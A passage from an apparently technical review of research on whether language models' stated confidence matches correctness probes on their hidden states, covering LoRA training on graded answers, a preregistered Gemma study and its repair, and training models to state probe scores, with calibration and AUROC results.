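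The paper's opening examples, which include a bug in code and a suspicious search result, don't cover confidence in an answer. But researchers could use its lens to test whether the direction found by a correctness probe lies inside that space. If it lay outside, the model might base decisions on an internal signal of correctness and still be unable to report it. The lens covers only single-token concepts, so failing to find the direction there wouldn't prove that it lies outside the space.

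### Training on graded answers

If a little training can make stated confidence match the probe, the gap isn't caused by a fixed limit on what the model can say. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, provided early evidence with 7- and 13-billion-parameter models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families. They used LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a network and leaves its original weights unchanged. The trained copy judged whether a proposed answer was correct, and its confidence was the probability it gave to "yes", so the method is a trained form of P(True) and not quite stated confidence.

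Training on 1,000 graded answers worked almost as well as training on 20,000. A probe on the frozen model did well on multiple-choice questions, but open-ended questions required changing the model's hidden states. Models trained on one of these formats usually worked on the other too.

As a control, Kapoor and colleagues replaced the answers in the training data with incorrect ones but kept the original right-or-wrong labels, so the model could learn only which kinds of question it tended to get wrong. It then did about as well as the frozen probe, but much worse than after normal training. So normal training had taught the model something about the answers as well as the questions. What it learned wasn't specific to one model, since a trained Mistral 7B predicted Llama 2 7B's errors better than a trained Llama 2 7B did.

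### A preregistered failure and its repair

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* tested training a model directly on the confidence it states. Its author published the plan before the experiment, which makes it harder to report only what worked. He sampled ten answers to each trivia question from Gemma 3 4B, converted the number of correct answers into a confidence target from 5% to 95%, and trained the model with LoRA to state that target.

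The planned version failed, lowering the AUROC of stated confidence from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy on the questions by 7.6 percentage points. It used only questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid training the model on wrong answers. That removed 893 of the 2,000 questions and nearly all the low confidence targets, so the model could do well in training by always stating 95%.

In an unplanned follow-up, the author put those questions back, and the AUROC rose to 0.774, close to the 0.805 of a probe on the original model. In a control with the same answers but shuffled confidence targets, it was 0.501, so the gain didn't come just from practising the format. The model now stated 5% confidence for about half its answers, which were right 22.3% of the time, and 95% for the other half, which were right 77.1% of the time. This usefully separates answers that are likely to be right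 from those that aren't, but the percentages aren't calibrated. Accuracy still fell by 7.5 points, so the training changed the answers too.

Some of the gain carried over to MMLU, where AUROC rose from 0.535 to 0.616. Accuracy also rose from 54.2% to 77.4%, which is suspiciously large for training on trivia. A change in reply format may explain part of this increase, but the shuffled control is little help in checking that because it gave a readable answer to only 66 of 498 questions.

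### Teaching a model to state the probe's score

In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two reasoning models, Qwen3 14B and Ministral 3 8B, to state a probe's score. The probe used the hidden state between the reasoning and the answer, and was trained only on TriviaQA.

Before any further training, the probe was far better calibrated than stated confidence. For Qwen, the probe's ECE was 0.015 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.178 for stated confidence. On three other sets of factual questions, the probe's ECE was at most 0.078, while that of stated confidence ranged from 0.436 to 0.661. The probe also ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.826 on Natural Questions, compared with 0.705 for stated confidence. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the researchers scored each signal on the answers it covered, and Qwen stated no readable confidence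 for 28% of its answers on Natural Questions.

The probe mostly identified which questions the model knew the answer to, rather than which of its several answers to one question were right. Among answers to the same question, its AUROC was only 0.650 for Qwen, and choosing the answer it rated highest was hardly better than choosing the most common one.

To train a model to state the probe's scores, Xi and colleagues sampled 20 replies to each training question and replaced the model's stated confidence with the probe's score, including in the reasoning. Another language model checked that the tone of each reply still fitted the number. They then trained the base version of the same model on 10,000 of the edited replies, after which it could state its confidence without the probe. The table also includes a control that kept the original numbers and a version that replaced them with the share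 of the model's samples that were right.

| Model and confidence target | TriviaQA, ECE | TriviaQA, AUROC | New sets, ECE | New sets, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, no extra training | 0.178 | 0.825 | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| Qwen3 14B, original numbers | 0.159 | 0.814 | 0.522 | 0.723 |
| Qwen3 14B, share of samples right | 0.093 | 0.878 | 0.227 | 0.747 |
| Qwen3 14B, probe scores | 0.024 | 0.928 | 0.113 | 0.783 |
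| Ministral 3 8B, no extra training | 0.247 | 0.669 | 0.634 | 0.636 |
| Ministral 3 8B, share of samples right | 0.123 | 0.826 | 0.251 | 0.734 |
| Ministral 3 8B, probe scores | 0.029 | 0.887 | 0.140 | 0.783 |

Training on the original numbers did almost nothing, so the improvement comes from the new targets. The improvement also holds on factual questions from other sources, although calibration is worse there than on trivia. In a separate experiment on multiple-choice questions, training raised Qwen's AUROC on MMLU from 0.729 to 0.854, close to the probe's 0.857. AUROC also rose from 0.697 to 0.843 on MMLU-Pro, which is harder and was not in the training data.

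Surprisingly, the probe's scores made better targets than the share of samples that were right, even though that share more accurately estimated how often the model would succeed. Xi and colleagues suggest that the model can learn the probe's ranking because the information is already in its hidden states, while the sample shares include variation that it can only memorise. A further test on Qwen fits this explanation. Combining the probe's ranking with the sample shares' values gave an ECE of 0.145 on the new sets, while combining the sample shares' ranking with the probe's values gave 0.233.

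The training passes the probe's errors on to the models. When Qwen chose the same wrong answer however the options were ordered, the probe still gave it an average confidence of 0.67, and the trained models stayed confident too. On a set of competition maths problems, the probe's ranking of answers was still useful but its percentages were no longer accurate, so the method probably needs new graded examples for each broad kind of task.

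### What training implies for trends with size

*Making LLMs Say What They Know* (2026), by the same author, extended the Gemma study to eight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters and used probe scores as the training targets instead. At 7 to 32 billion parameters, stated confidence recovered 91% to 115% of the probe's discrimination. At 70 billion, two-stage training closed 66% of the gap between stated confidence and the probe, reaching an AUROC of 0.797.

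The two figures may measure different things, so the apparently weaker effect of training in the largest models may not be real. If stated confidence starts at an AUROC of 0.55 and the probe scores 0.80, a trained score of 0.728 is 91% of the probe's AUROC but closes only 71% of the gap. The 70B figure also comes from a different training procedure, and it is calculated from the probabilities of the confidence tokens rather than the number the model writes. The study therefore shows that large models respond to this training, but not whether they respond better or worse than small ones.

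The trained signal held up on new factual questions, with AUROCs of 0.757 on Natural Questions and 0.834 on PopQA. The author also exchanged hidden states at the token where the model gives its confidence. This transferred about 90% of the effect in either direction, while an exchange in the middle of the question left the score at chance. He concludes that the untrained models had a routing problem, meaning that the signal existed but didn't reach what they said. The experiment shows where the effect occurs, but training can build a new connection, so its success can't show whether the untrained model was already using the signal for something else.

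The large effect that training can have on stated confidence matters more for size trends. In Kapoor and colleagues' tests, prompting the best untrained model gave a much worse confidence signal than the weakest trained model, Llama 2 7B. In Xi and colleagues' study, before training, the 14B model's stated confidence had an AUROC 0.079 higher than the 8B model's on new question sets. After both models learned to state their probes' scores, the difference was zero. The two models come from different developers, so this isn't a controlled test of size, but it shows that a difference between untrained models can disappear with training.

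A trend in untrained stated confidence therefore partly reflects how developers trained each model. If stated confidence stays flat as models grow, the developer may have tuned every size to sound equally sure. If it improves, the larger models may have had more training that rewards accurate confidence. Neither result shows how well a model of a given size could report what its hidden states contain. Measuring that would require giving every size in one family the same confidence training, with shuffled targets as a control, and comparing each model's stated confidence with its probe's predictions on new questions.
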